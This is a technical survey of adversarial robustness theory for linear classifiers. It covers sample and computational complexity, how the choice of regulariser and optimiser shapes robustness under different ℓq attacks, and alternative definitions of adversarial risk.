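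Learning is hard when the attack budget equals the margin. A slightly tilted hyperplane still classifies the unperturbed data correctly, but the adversary can push the nearest points across it. To place the hyperplane exactly, the learner needs enough of the rare examples close to the margin.

If the classes are further apart, so that a classifier could withstand a budget of ε + γ when the adversary has only ε, the extra data is no longer needed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an algorithm whose expected adversarial risk is of order Δ²/(γ²n), where Δ is the diameter of the data. This bound does not depend explicitly on the number of features, although Δ may grow with that number.

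A cruder measure of difficulty misses the difference. The VC dimension, which determines how much data a learner needs in the worst case over all distributions, is d + 1 for linear classifiers both with and without an attack. The standard problem is therefore just as hard in the worst case, and the gap opens only on data where a large margin makes standard learning easy. (Other general bounds also depend on the norm that the learner uses to limit the weights.)

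### Fitting wrong labels without harm

When there are many more features than examples, a linear classifier can fit every training label, including wrong ones. This overfitting is called benign if the classifier's risk on new data is still close to the lowest possible. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) showed that adversarial training can also overfit benignly.

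The data come from a mixture with independent noise in each coordinate, and a small fraction η of the labels are wrong. The number of features must be at least a large constant times both n‖μ‖₂² and n² log n. With so many features, the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another. The classifier can therefore fit a wrongly labelled example by adding weight in that example's direction, which hardly affects its predictions on other inputs.

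After long training, the adversarial risk is at most

η + exp(−C (A − εB)²),

where C is a constant and A, which measures how well the learned weights align with μ, is roughly ‖μ‖₂²/√d minus a term for the training attack. The factor B is 1 for q up to 2 and d^(1/q* − 1/2) for q above 2. The corresponding bound on standard risk is the same without εB. At equal ε, the gap between the two bounds therefore widens as q rises above 2. With 10,000 features, B is 4.6 for ℓ3 and 10 for ℓ4, and it approaches 100 as q grows. B is the largest possible value of ‖w‖_q*/‖w‖₂, so the widening would disappear if the ℓq budget shrank in proportion to B.

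For the risk to approach η as d grows with n fixed, ‖μ‖₂ must grow faster than d^(1/4) but no faster than √d. The lower limit matches the setting of Schmidt and colleagues, where dividing the inputs by σ gives μ a length of about d^(1/4). For q up to 2, the budget can be as large as a constant. For q above 2, Chen and colleagues require it to be at most of order ‖μ‖₂/d^(1/q*). When q is large, this limit is far smaller than a typical entry of a dense μ. Their bound allows a larger budget, up to a small multiple of ‖μ‖₂²/d^(1/q*).

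The theorem covers every finite q but not ℓ∞, which Chen and colleagues tested in simulations. They trained on 50 examples with 10% wrong labels, using an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 or an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. Training error reached zero in every case. When ‖μ‖₂ was d^0.3 or d^0.4, both standard and adversarial risk fell steadily towards 10% as features were added. When it was d^0.2, both risks fell at first and then rose. In the supplement to the 2023 version, they report similar trends for neural networks with one hidden layer.

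### Computation when the wrong labels follow no pattern

A learner may have enough data and still be unable to find a good classifier in a reasonable time. If some linear classifier is perfect under attack, or if the wrong labels occur at random, polynomial-time algorithms exist for every ℓq norm. The problem becomes much harder when the wrong labels may follow any pattern at all. Without assumptions about the inputs, it is then hard even to do slightly better than guessing, with no adversary present, as *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (2026) recalls. (A halfspace is the set of inputs to which a linear classifier gives one label.)

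Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, therefore relax the goal in two ways. The learned classifier only has to withstand attacks with a slightly smaller budget, say 0.9ε, and its error under those attacks may be slightly larger than the best possible error at budget ε, say 1.1 times that error plus a tolerance τ. They scale the inputs to have size at most 1 in the attack norm, so ε is a fraction of the maximum input size. The learner must be proper, meaning it returns a linear classifier.

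| Attack norm | Running time | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| ℓq, with q fixed, from 2 up to but not including ∞ | 2^O(1/ε²) × a polynomial in d/τ | O(1/(ε²τ²)) |
| ℓ∞ | d^O(1/ε²) × a polynomial in 1/τ | O(log d/(ε²τ²)) |

Here O(·) means at most a constant times the quantity in brackets. Under ℓ2, doubling the number of features multiplies the computation time by a fixed factor, whatever the budget. Under ℓ∞, that factor grows exponentially with 1/ε². The amount of data needed differs far less between the norms, by a factor of log d.

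The algorithm keeps a list of examples and runs an online learner on them, a method that updates its weights after each mistake. It then picks a random example that the current classifier gets wrong under attack, adds it to the list, and repeats. As long as the classifier's error is clearly above the optimum, there is a reasonable chance that the best classifier gets the chosen example right. If this happens for every choice, the online learner can make only a limited number M of mistakes, so the algorithm soon finds a good classifier. M such choices in a row are unlikely, so the algorithm has to restart a number of times that is exponential in M.

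For ℓq with finite q, M is of order q/ε², and for ℓ∞ it is of order log d/ε². The running time is exponential in M, so for ℓ∞ it is a power of d. The exponent for ℓq grows with q. When q reaches log d, the two running times agree, and an ℓq ball and an ℓ∞ ball differ in size by only a constant factor. The jump at q = ∞ is therefore less abrupt than it appears in the table.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that no proper learner for ℓ∞ can be much faster, assuming the randomised Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis. Their result rules out a running time of f(1/ε) × d^o(1/ε²) × a polynomial in 1/τ for any function f, where o(1/ε²) is an exponent that grows more slowly than 1/ε². The hypothesis is an unproven conjecture about 3SAT, the problem of satisfying many short logical conditions at once. The conjecture is that even randomised algorithms need time exponential in the number of variables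 to distinguish satisfiable instances from those in which every assignment violates a constant fraction of the conditions.

The problems built for the proof suggest why d has such a large exponent. The intended solution to each problem has k non-zero weights, each of size 1/k. On inputs made of random signs, its score typically has size 1/√k, so an attack budget of ε corresponds to about 1/ε² non-zero weights. Trying every way of choosing 1/ε² features out of d takes about d^(1/ε²) steps, and the theorem rules out any substantially faster method.

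The result applies only when the learner gives up no more than a small constant fraction of the budget, so a faster algorithm that withstands, say, a tenth of ε remains possible. It also does not cover improper learners, which may return classifiers that are not linear. For ℓ2, *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) had already shown that an exponential dependence on the budget is close to unavoidable for proper learners, and it also left the improper case open.

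### Faster learning on well-behaved inputs

Assumptions about the inputs make arbitrary label noise easier to handle. A common one is that the inputs follow a log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian or a uniform distribution over a convex region. For such data, *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (Zou, Frei and Gu, 2021) bounds the error of ordinary gradient-based adversarial training. OPT denotes the lowest adversarial risk of any linear classifier under the given attack.

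| Loss used in training | Bound for ℓ2 attacks | Bound for ℓ∞ attacks |
|---|---|---|
| convex, such as the logistic loss | √OPT | d^(1/4)√OPT + d^(1/2) OPT |
| sigmoid-shaped, not convex | OPT | d^(1/4) OPT |

The bounds omit constant factors and, for the convex losses, logarithmic factors. Without these factors, if OPT is 1% and there are 10,000 features, the ℓ2 bound is 10% for the convex losses and 1% for the sigmoid loss. The ℓ∞ bound is above 100% for the convex losses, which guarantees nothing, and 10% for the sigmoid loss.

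The factor d^(1/4) for the sigmoid loss is a worst case. The full bound multiplies it by the square root of ‖w‖₂, where w is the best classifier scaled so that ‖w‖₁ = 1. The factor remains if w has a single non-zero weight, since ‖w‖₂ is then 1, but cancels if all the weights are equal, since ‖w‖₂ is then 1/√d. Zou and colleagues prove only upper bounds, which do not establish that ℓ∞ training does worse.

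*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) came closer to the optimum for ℓ2. Its algorithm handles arbitrary label noise on log-concave inputs without heavy tails, using d^Õ(1/τ²) time and examples, where Õ also hides logarithms. The standard risk of the learned classifier exceeds that of the best linear classifier by at most a constant times τ, and at most a constant times (ε + τ) of all inputs lie within ℓ2 distance ε of an input with a different prediction. The best earlier algorithm took about as long but did not guarantee robustness, so ℓ2 robustness adds almost no running time.

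That earlier algorithm fits a polynomial to the labels and predicts its sign. A polynomial's sign can change so often that most inputs lie close to a point where it changes, even when the labels come from a simple hyperplane. Lange and Vasilyan restrict the fit to polynomials that rarely change sign under small random perturbations. They then smooth the result into a nonlinear classifier by checking how often random perturbations of each input change the prediction, and reversing the prediction if it changes too often.

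For Gaussian inputs, a proper learner would not need the smoothing, because a hyperplane is automatically robust to small ℓ2 attacks. The probability that a Gaussian input with unit variance lies within ℓ2 distance ε of any given hyperplane is at most about 0.80ε. The fastest proper algorithm known in 2025 took d^O(1/τ⁴) time. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) has since reduced the running time, which now matches that of the best improper algorithms at moderate accuracy and is close to it at high accuracy.

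This automatic protection does not extend to ℓ∞ perturbations. For a hyperplane through the origin with 10,000 equal weights and a budget of 0.005, an ℓ2 adversary can change the prediction on 0.4% of Gaussian inputs, while an ℓ∞ adversary can change it on 38%. A proper learner designed only to achieve low standard risk may return such a classifier.

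## Which regulariser or optimiser suits which attack norm?

A learner with few examples usually limits the size of the weights, and must choose a norm to measure it. The common advice is to penalise the weights in the dual of the attack's norm: the ℓ1 norm of w against ℓ∞ attacks, the ℓ2 norm against ℓ2 attacks, and the largest absolute weight against ℓ1 attacks. This advice comes from bounds on how much worse a classifier can do on new examples than on its training set. The advice has exceptions, and the choice of optimiser can have the same effect as a penalty.

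### Fitting coin flips

The bounds use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of classifiers can fit random labels. Toss a fair coin for each of the n training examples to get signs σᵢ = ±1, and find the classifier in the class whose scores agree best with the signs. The complexity is the average agreement over many rounds of tosses:

R = E[ max over w of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ w·xᵢ ].

If a class of classifiers can fit random labels well, low training error is weak evidence of low error on new examples.

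Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, applied this measure to adversarial training by putting the robust margin in place of the score. Call the result R_adv. For a loss that lies between 0 and 1 and falls with the margin at a slope of at most L, every classifier in the class satisfies

expected adversarial loss ≤ adversarial training loss + 2L R_adv + 4.1/√n

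at once, with a probability of at least 95%.

Suppose the learner allows only weights with ‖w‖_r ≤ W. Under an ℓq attack, the sum inside R_adv splits into two parts:

Σᵢ σᵢ(yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖_q*) = w·(Σᵢ σᵢyᵢxᵢ) − ε‖w‖_q* Σᵢ σᵢ.

The part without ε gives the ordinary complexity R. In the other part, the sum of n coin flips typically has size √n. Half the time it is negative, and the best fit to the coin flips can then gain from a large dual norm. If r is at most q*, the dual norm can be no larger than W. If r is above q*, equal weights push it up to W d^(1/q* − 1/r). Hence

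R_adv ≤ R + ε W max(d^(1/q* − 1/r), 1) / (2√n).

Yin and colleagues proved this for ℓ∞ attacks, with a constant twice as large. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, by Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, extended it to every ℓq attack. For ℓ∞, Yin and colleagues also proved that R_adv is never smaller than R, and never smaller than a constant times the added term, so no proof can remove the power of d from R_adv.

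Under an ℓ∞ attack, q* is 1, so the factor is √d if the learner limits the ℓ2 norm (r = 2) and 1 if it limits the ℓ1 norm (r = 1). With 784 pixels, 1,000 examples and ε = 0.1, the added term is 0.044W for r = 2 and 0.0016W for r = 1. Under an ℓ2 attack, the factor does not depend on d for either of these values of r, and under an ℓ1 attack it does not depend on d for any r.

The bound has no power of d for any r up to q*, so the bound alone is not enough to single out the dual norm. But ‖w‖_r falls as r rises, so for a given W a larger r allows more classifiers, and r = q* is the largest that avoids the power of d. This is consistent with the spam filter results of Demontis and colleagues, where the filter that penalised the largest absolute weight lost accuracy most slowly under sparse attacks.

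Yin and colleagues tested the advice on linear classifiers for MNIST digits, using ℓ∞ adversarial training on 1,000 images with an added ℓ1 penalty. A stronger penalty narrowed the gap between training and test error under attack, both for these classifiers and for a four-layer neural network. A narrow gap doesn't guarantee a low test error, however, because a classifier with all weights at zero has no gap but can't tell digits apart.

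They also found that the gap widened as the number of pixels rose from 196 to 784 to 3,136. They halved the brightness whenever they split a pixel into four, to keep the Euclidean length of each image constant. A fixed ℓ∞ budget is then twice as large relative to the pixel values, which is enough to make the attack stronger. Copying pixels at full brightness would leave the ℓ∞ distance to the hyperplane unchanged, so the result doesn't mean that extra pixels are harmful by themselves.

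### When the dual norm is the wrong choice

The comparison of added terms uses the same W for every norm, but a useful class must contain a classifier that performs well, and the W this requires depends on r. At 784 pixels, the two values above, 0.044W and 0.0016W, are equal if the ℓ1 limit has to be 28 times the ℓ2 limit. This ratio is needed exactly when the right classifier gives all pixels weights of equal magnitude.

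Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, worked out what follows. They assume that some true weight vector w* classifies every example correctly under attack. Scale it so that all robust margins are at least 1. The learner then needs a limit of only W = ‖w*‖_r, and can pick the robust separator with the smallest ℓr norm. Under ℓ∞ attacks, its adversarial risk is at most of order

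- for r = 1: ‖w*‖₁ (max‖xᵢ‖_∞ √(2 log 2d) + ε) / √n,
- for r = 2: ‖w*‖₂ (max‖xᵢ‖₂ + ε√d) / √n,

plus a term that depends only on n and the confidence level.

Which bound is smaller depends on whether w* and the inputs are sparse or dense. Suppose a dense vector has d entries of size about 1, and a sparse vector has k such entries and zeros elsewhere. The table gives both bounds for d = 512 and k = 4, omitting constants and the 1/√n factor.

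| True weights | Inputs | Bound for r = 1 | Bound for r = 2 | Better choice against ℓ∞ attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dense | dense | 1,280 + 512ε | 512 + 512ε | ℓ2 slightly at ε = 0, then little difference |
| sparse | dense | 10 + 4ε | 45 + 45ε | ℓ1 at every ε |
| dense | sparse | 1,280 + 512ε | 45 + 512ε | ℓ2, even under attack |
| sparse | sparse | 10 + 4ε | 4 + 45ε | little difference at ε = 0, then ℓ1 |

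When the true weights are dense and the inputs sparse, the ℓ2 penalty beats the dual norm. Sparse inputs have a small Euclidean length, which favours the ℓ2 penalty (r = 2) even without an attack. This advantage remains under attack because ‖w*‖₁ is about √d‖w*‖₂ for dense weights, so both bounds grow with ε at the same rate. The factor √d disadvantages the ℓ2 penalty only when the true weights are sparse.

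When both are sparse, the two penalties perform about equally well without an attack, but the ℓ2 bound grows more than ten times as fast with ε as the other bound. A learner who chose the penalty by its performance on unperturbed data would not see this difference.

These bounds are loose. Even with 1,000 examples, √n is only about 32, so both bounds in the rows with dense weights are far above 100%. We can use them as a rough guide to which penalty is better, but not to predict an error rate.

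Tsilivis and colleagues checked the predictions in simulations with 512 features and between 64 and 1,024 training examples. They compared robust separators with a small ℓ1 norm to those with a small ℓ2 norm. With sparse weights and dense inputs, the ℓ1 solutions were already better without an attack, and their lead grew at a budget of ε*/4, where ε* is the largest ℓ∞ budget at which some linear classifier still gets every training example right. With dense weights and very sparse inputs, the ℓ1 solutions had no advantage at some budgets, as the bounds predict.

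In the case where both are dense, the two solutions did about equally well without an attack. Under attack, the ℓ1 solutions had a robust accuracy more than 20 percentage points higher when training examples were scarce, although the bounds had suggested a rough tie. At ε = ε*/2, however, the more robust ℓ1 solutions were less accurate than the ℓ2 solutions on unperturbed data.

### Scarce data and the best exponent

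The exact formulas of Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) help explain the 20 points. The formulas cover any ℓr penalty with any ℓq attack for q above 1, in the teacher model (Gaussian inputs labelled by a hidden weight vector) with n and d growing together. For ℓ∞ attacks, Vilucchio and colleagues set ε = ε̃/√d with ε̃ fixed. With 1,000 features and ε̃ = 0.2, the adversary can move each coordinate, which has a standard deviation of 1, by about 0.006.

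In a comparison of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ3 penalties at ε̃ = 0.2, the ℓ1 penalty gave the lowest adversarial risk when the sample ratio α was small. The comparison used the logistic loss and no label noise, and the strength of each penalty was tuned for the lowest error. The ℓ1 penalty did better because its boundary error goes to zero as α does, which is not true of the other two.

The ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties differ under an ℓ∞ attack because they produce different numbers of non-zero weights. With an ℓ1 penalty, the solution generally has at most n non-zero weights, where n is the number of training examples. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is therefore at most √n, and an ℓ∞ attack of size ε lowers the margin, measured in standard deviations of the score, by at most ε√n. With an ℓ2 penalty, the solution is close to a sum of the training inputs, so its weights behave like Gaussian draws and the ratio is about 0.80√d,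 where d is the number of features.

With 1,000 features and 10 examples, the ratio is at most 3.2 for the ℓ1 penalty and about 25 for the ℓ2 penalty. At ε̃ = 0.2, this gives a boundary error of less than one percentage point for ℓ1 and about six points for ℓ2. In the simulations of Tsilivis and colleagues, with 512 features and 64 examples, the corresponding ratios are 8 and roughly 18. Adversarial training lowers the second ratio somewhat, because it sets some small weights to zero even without a penalty. The ℓ1 penalty keeps its advantage however dense the hidden weights are, because the learner can't recover them from so few examples, and a wrong dense guess gives the adversary more to attack than a wrong sparse one.

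As the sample ratio α approaches zero, standard risk approaches 50% under every penalty. The adversarial risk at ε̃ = 0.2 therefore approaches 50% with the ℓ1 penalty and about 56% with the ℓ2 penalty. Neither classifier is useful at these ratios, since one that always gives the same answer also has a risk of 50%. The comparison matters more at moderate ratios, where Vilucchio and colleagues found that ℓ1 is better than ℓ2 if the budget is large and the data are scarce.

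They then searched for the best exponent r at α = 1, trying 50 values at each of ten ℓ∞ budgets, with the penalty strength retuned. For very small budgets the best exponent was near 2, which suits Gaussian data, and it fell smoothly to 1 as the budget grew. At intermediate budgets, an exponent between 1 and 2 did better than either 1 or 2, so a learner who tries only ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties can miss the best choice.

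The best r also moved towards the dual exponent for other attacks at α = 0.1. Under ℓ1.5 attacks, whose dual exponent is 3, the best r approached 3 as the budget grew, and under ℓ2 attacks it approached 2. Fixing the penalty strength at 0.0001 instead of tuning it gave qualitatively similar results. The dual norm was also the best of the three penalties tested against an ellipsoidal attack set. These results are all for dense Gaussian inputs, and the case with dense weights and sparse inputs remains an exception.

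In regression, ℓ∞ training can produce sparse weights with no penalty at all. The adversarial squared loss is the average of (|eᵢ| + ε‖w‖₁)², where eᵢ = yᵢ − w·xᵢ is the prediction error on example i. Expanding the square gives

average of eᵢ² + 2ε‖w‖₁ × (average of |eᵢ|) + ε²‖w‖₁².

The last two terms penalise the ℓ1 norm, much like the lasso, a standard method that adds λ‖w‖₁ to the squared error to get sparse weights. Adversarial training sets all the weights to zero if |Σᵢ yᵢxᵢⱼ| ≤ ε Σᵢ|yᵢ| for every feature j. When there are more features than examples, the lasso leaves some error on the training data for any λ above zero, but adversarial training fits the data exactly if ε is small enough, because the middle term has a kink where the errors are zero. Its solution then has the smallest ℓ1 norm of all exact fits.

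### The optimiser as a hidden penalty

When a linear classifier can separate the training data, many weight vectors classify every example correctly. The training loss alone does not determine which of their directions training finds, so the result also depends on the optimiser. An optimiser's tendency to favour certain directions is called implicit bias.

Steepest descent is a family of optimisers with one member for each norm. Each step takes the weight change that lowers the loss fastest among all those of a given size in that norm. The calculation is the same as for the worst perturbation, with the loss gradient in place of w. In ℓ2 this gives ordinary gradient descent, which follows the negative gradient. In ℓ1 it gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest absolute gradient. In ℓ∞ it gives sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, in the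 direction opposite to the sign of its gradient.

Gunasekar and colleagues proved in 2018 that, with the exponential loss and no attack, steepest descent in ℓr approaches the direction of the separator with the smallest ℓr norm. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) combines this result with the formula for the distance to the hyperplane. The separator with the smallest ℓr norm is also the one farthest from its nearest training example, measured in the dual of ℓr. In ordinary training, coordinate descent therefore gives the greatest possible robustness on the training set against ℓ∞ attacks, gradient descent against ℓ2 attacks, and sign descent against ℓ1 attacks.

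The earlier example, with training inputs (2, 1) and (5, 2) already multiplied by their labels, is small enough to check by hand. The last three columns give the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest training example, which is (2, 1) in every case.

| Optimiser | Weights, up to scale | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
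| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.12 | 1.5 |

Each optimiser performs best in one column. All three classifiers classify both training examples correctly, so their accuracy on unperturbed training data is the same.

Adding a very weak explicit penalty, λ‖w‖_q*, to the loss has the same effect. As λ goes to zero, the direction of the weights approaches the separator most robust to ℓq attacks on the training set. Faghri and colleagues point out that neither method needs a value for ε, whereas adversarial training reached the same classifier in their tests only with the largest ε that the data allow. In simulations with more features than examples, the differences between the optimisers grew with the ratio of features to examples.

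Robustness on the training set still doesn't guarantee low adversarial risk. In the Gaussian mixture, averaging the examples gave a more accurate classifier than the maximum-margin separator that gradient descent finds, and with unit noise the averaging classifier remains more accurate under every ℓ2 attack.

### Adding adversarial training

Tsilivis and colleagues extended the result to adversarial training. If the data are robustly separable under an ℓq attack, steepest descent in ℓr with very small steps approaches the robust separator with the smallest ℓr norm, that is, the solution to

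minimise ‖w‖_r subject to yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖_q* ≥ 1 for every i.

The proof tracks the logarithm of the loss. Let γ be the largest robust margin that a classifier with an ℓr norm of 1 can achieve on every training example. Tsilivis and colleagues show that the gradient of the adversarial loss, measured in the dual norm of ℓr, is always at least γ times the loss. So log(1/loss) rises by at least γ for each unit of ℓr distance the weights travel. The smallest robust margin is at least log(1/loss), because no single example's loss can exceed the total. The distance the weights travel is also at least the distance between their starting and final positions. Therefore, as the weights grow without limit, the smallest robust margin divided by ‖w‖_r approaches γ, its largest possible value.

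Under ℓ∞ attacks, gradient descent involves two norms, ℓ1 from the attack and ℓ2 from the optimiser. Following Li and colleagues, Tsilivis and colleagues rewrite the problem as minimising ‖w‖_r + λ‖w‖_q* over the weights that give every example an ordinary margin of at least 1, where λ increases with ε. A larger attack budget ε therefore makes the optimiser's norm, ‖w‖_r, less important. Under ℓ2 attacks both norms are ℓ2, so ℓ2 adversarial training does not change the direction gradient descent finds.

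In the example with two training inputs, coordinate descent uses only the first feature at every ℓ∞ budget. Gradient descent gives the second feature less weight as the budget grows and drops it at ε = 1. Sign descent keeps the weights equal for budgets below 1, then drops the second feature too. All three methods give the same classifier for budgets between 1 and 2, and separability ends at 2.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove that any classifier that withstands the largest possible budget ε* on the training set is a best robust separator for every r. In their simulations, the advantage of coordinate descent over gradient descent grew as ε rose from 0 to ε*/4. The theorem implies that the two should perform alike at ε*, so the choice of optimiser should matter most at intermediate budgets.

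Coordinate descent changes one weight at a time, which is slow for large models, and Tsilivis and colleagues had difficulty running it at large ε. Another way to get a small ℓ1 norm is to keep gradient descent but reparametrise the weights. In a diagonal linear network, each weight is a difference of two squares, wᵢ = aᵢ² − bᵢ², and the learner trains a and b instead of w. This doesn't change which classifiers the model can represent.

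On such a network, gradient descent favours solutions in which Σ(aᵢ² + bᵢ²) is small. For a given wᵢ, aᵢ² + bᵢ² is smallest when one of the two numbers is zero and the other is √|wᵢ|, which makes it equal to |wᵢ|. The total is then ‖w‖₁, so gradient descent favours a small ℓ1 norm, as coordinate descent does. The theorem guarantees only that gradient descent approaches a point where no small change helps to first order, which may not be the best solution. In the simulations, however, both diagonal networks and coordinate descent did better under ℓ∞ attacks than gradient descent applied directly to w.

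Faghri and colleagues give a second example of how architecture affects robustness. A linear network with one convolutional layer and then an ordinary linear layer, trained by gradient descent on unperturbed data, tends towards weights whose Fourier coefficients have a small ℓ1 norm. It is therefore most robust to perturbations whose amplitude is limited at each frequency. This attack set differs from any ℓq ball of pixel changes. In their simulations, the network approached this solution slowly.

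### Adam, Muon and neural networks

Adam, a very common optimiser for neural networks, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Without the averaging, each gradient is divided by its absolute value, so Adam becomes sign descent, which on a linear classifier would favour robustness to ℓ1 attacks. But Adam also adds a small constant to the denominator. On separable data the gradients shrink towards zero, and once they are far below that constant, the steps are nearly proportional to the gradient. After long enough training, Adam should therefore behave more like gradient descent, so which attack it suits may depend on when training stops.

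Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, replaces each update with the nearest matrix whose rows or columns are orthonormal. A linear classifier for two classes has a single row of weights, so apart from averaging over past steps, Muon only changes the length of the gradient. In this case it has the same bias as gradient descent and suits ℓ2 attacks. With more than two classes, the weights form a matrix with several rows, and the comparison with ℓr norms of a single vector no longer applies.

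The pairing of optimisers and attacks does not carry over directly to neural networks. In 2024, Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to tell 2s from 7s on small subsets of MNIST. With ℓ∞ training at ε = 0.2, gradient descent and sign descent both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images. On test images, sign descent averaged 4.1 percentage points higher over three runs, even though in a linear classifier it favours a small ℓ∞ norm, the least suitable of the three norms against this attack. Sign descent also maintained its robust accuracy late in training, while gradient descent's declined. Without an attack, the choice of optimiser made little difference.

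The order reversed for convolutional networks classifying all ten digits, where gradient descent gave the higher robust accuracy. The two optimisers again differed most when the budget was large and there were few training images.

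## What if the perturbation may not change the true label?

The usual definition of adversarial risk treats the original input's label as correct, however the adversary changes the input. If an adversary turns a picture of a 3 into a genuine 7, a classifier that answers "7" counts as wrong. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) object that such a change does not fool the classifier. When two inputs with different true labels lie within ε of each other, a classifier that labels both correctly must change its answer between them, and the usual definition penalises it for doing so.

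### Other definitions of a successful attack

Suggala and colleagues compare the classifier with a reference classifier g, such as human vision. An attack counts only if the classifier and g agreed on the original input and the perturbation changes the classifier's answer but not g's.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, prefer to compare the classifier's answer on the perturbed input with that input's true label, because only this comparison guarantees that the classifier is wrong. Their definition agrees with the usual one, which uses the original input's label, if no allowed perturbation changes the true label. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) also uses the perturbed input's true label, because under the usual definition even the true rule can have positive adversarial risk. It acknowledges that the usual definition is easier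 to apply, since it needs only the original input's label.

Asking people is one way to find the true label of a perturbed image. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes an algorithm that searches for the smallest change that turns an image into a member of another class. The change counts as successful if more than 70% of a panel agree on a new label.

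The problem also affects training. In the linear model of *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021), the labels have no noise, but after an adversary with a budget of 0.1 perturbs the training examples, the true rule misclassifies about 8% of them. Adversarial training on such examples amounts to training with some wrong labels.

### Does the conflict between accuracy and robustness disappear?

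Suggala and colleagues proved that if g is the most accurate classifier possible, it minimises every weighted sum of standard risk and their version of adversarial risk. Under the usual definition of adversarial risk, the result also requires that the most accurate classifier never change its prediction within ε of an example. Gaussian classes never meet this condition because they overlap. Suggala's team tested the result on inputs that filled two squares with a gap of 2 between them, with 30% of the labels wrong. Linear classifiers trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept the lowest possible standard risk, 30%, at every budget up to 1. At larger budgets the standard risk could rise.

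Tsipras and colleagues give an example with one strong feature and many weak ones. An attack that reverses the weak features also changes the prediction of the most accurate classifier, so it is not adversarial under the new definition. The attack is adversarial again if g is a person who sees only the strong feature. This person is not the most accurate classifier, and the conflict between accuracy and robustness returns.

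One of their theorems shows that linear classifiers can still do very badly under the new definition. For example, let μ = (3, 0, …, 0) with unit noise, and let a classifier give the first feature a weight of 3 and each of 10,000 features irrelevant to the label a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Its standard risk is 0.22%, close to the best possible 0.13%. An ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 0.18 can lower the margin by 18 by changing only the irrelevant features. The mean margin then falls from 9 to −9, and the error rate rises to 99.8%.

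### Limiting movement towards the other class

Shi and Ding proposed a definition for Gaussian mixtures that needs no reference classifier. The adversary has an overall ℓ2 budget of ε, but may move an input by at most δ along the line through the two class centres. They call the results strong-adversarial examples. If θ is the angle between w and μ, the largest loss of margin is ‖w‖₂ times

β cos θ + √(ε² − β²) sin θ, where β is the smaller of δ and ε cos θ.

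One of their settings has 361 features, unit noise, ‖μ‖₂ = 4, ε = 5.7 and δ = 1.2. The classifier w = μ has an adversarial risk of 96% under the usual definition, but only 0.3% under their definition, where the perturbation may not change the true label. Tilting the classifier by 30 degrees leaves its standard risk below 0.1% but raises its adversarial risk under their definition to 64%. Alignment with μ therefore matters much more for resisting these attacks than for standard accuracy.

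Shi and Ding improved the alignment of a support vector machine by keeping its ten largest weights and setting the rest to zero. This worked well when one feature carried the whole signal but failed when they spread the same signal evenly over all the features.

### Attacks that leave the true score unchanged

Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) allow no movement along the true direction and solve the problem for every ℓq norm. They assume that the label depends on the input only through a true score w⋆·x, which determines the label or, if labels are noisy, the probability of each label. An attack that flips the prediction of a learned classifier w with no offset is consistent if it leaves the true score unchanged and inconsistent otherwise.

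The true score stays the same when w⋆·δ = 0, so a consistent perturbation lies in the slice of the ℓq ball that passes through the centre, perpendicular to w⋆. In three dimensions, the ℓ∞ ball is a cube, and the slice is a square if w⋆ = (0, 0, 1) and a regular hexagon if w⋆ = (1, 1, 1).

To find the strongest consistent attack, note that subtracting any multiple of w⋆ from w has no effect on the product with such a δ. By Hölder's inequality, for every number κ,

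|w·δ| = |(w − κw⋆)·δ| ≤ ε‖w − κw⋆‖_q*.

The best of these bounds uses the κ that makes the right side smallest. Call the resulting norm

dist = min over κ of ‖w − κw⋆‖_q*.

It is the ℓq* distance from w to the line through the origin and w⋆.

An adversary can reach this bound. Take the worst ordinary perturbation for the vector v = w − κw⋆ at the best κ. A small change in κ changes ‖v‖_q* at a rate proportional to the product of w⋆ with that perturbation. At the minimum the rate is zero, so the perturbation is perpendicular to w⋆ and therefore allowed. (For ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks the dual norm has kinks, and v may have several worst perturbations, but at least one of them is perpendicular to w⋆.) A consistent attack on x therefore exists if and only if

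ε × dist ≥ |w·x|.

This is the earlier condition for ordinary attacks, with dist in place of ‖w‖_q*. Since κ = 0 is allowed, dist is never larger than ‖w‖_q*, so a dual-norm penalty also limits consistent attacks. If w is a multiple of w⋆, dist is zero and no consistent attack exists.

### When the distance is a plain projection

For ℓ2, the nearest point on the line is the foot of the perpendicular from w, so the distance is the length of the component of w perpendicular to w⋆. This length is ‖w‖₂ sin θ, where θ is now the angle between w and w⋆. Shi and Ding's formula gives the same value when δ = 0.

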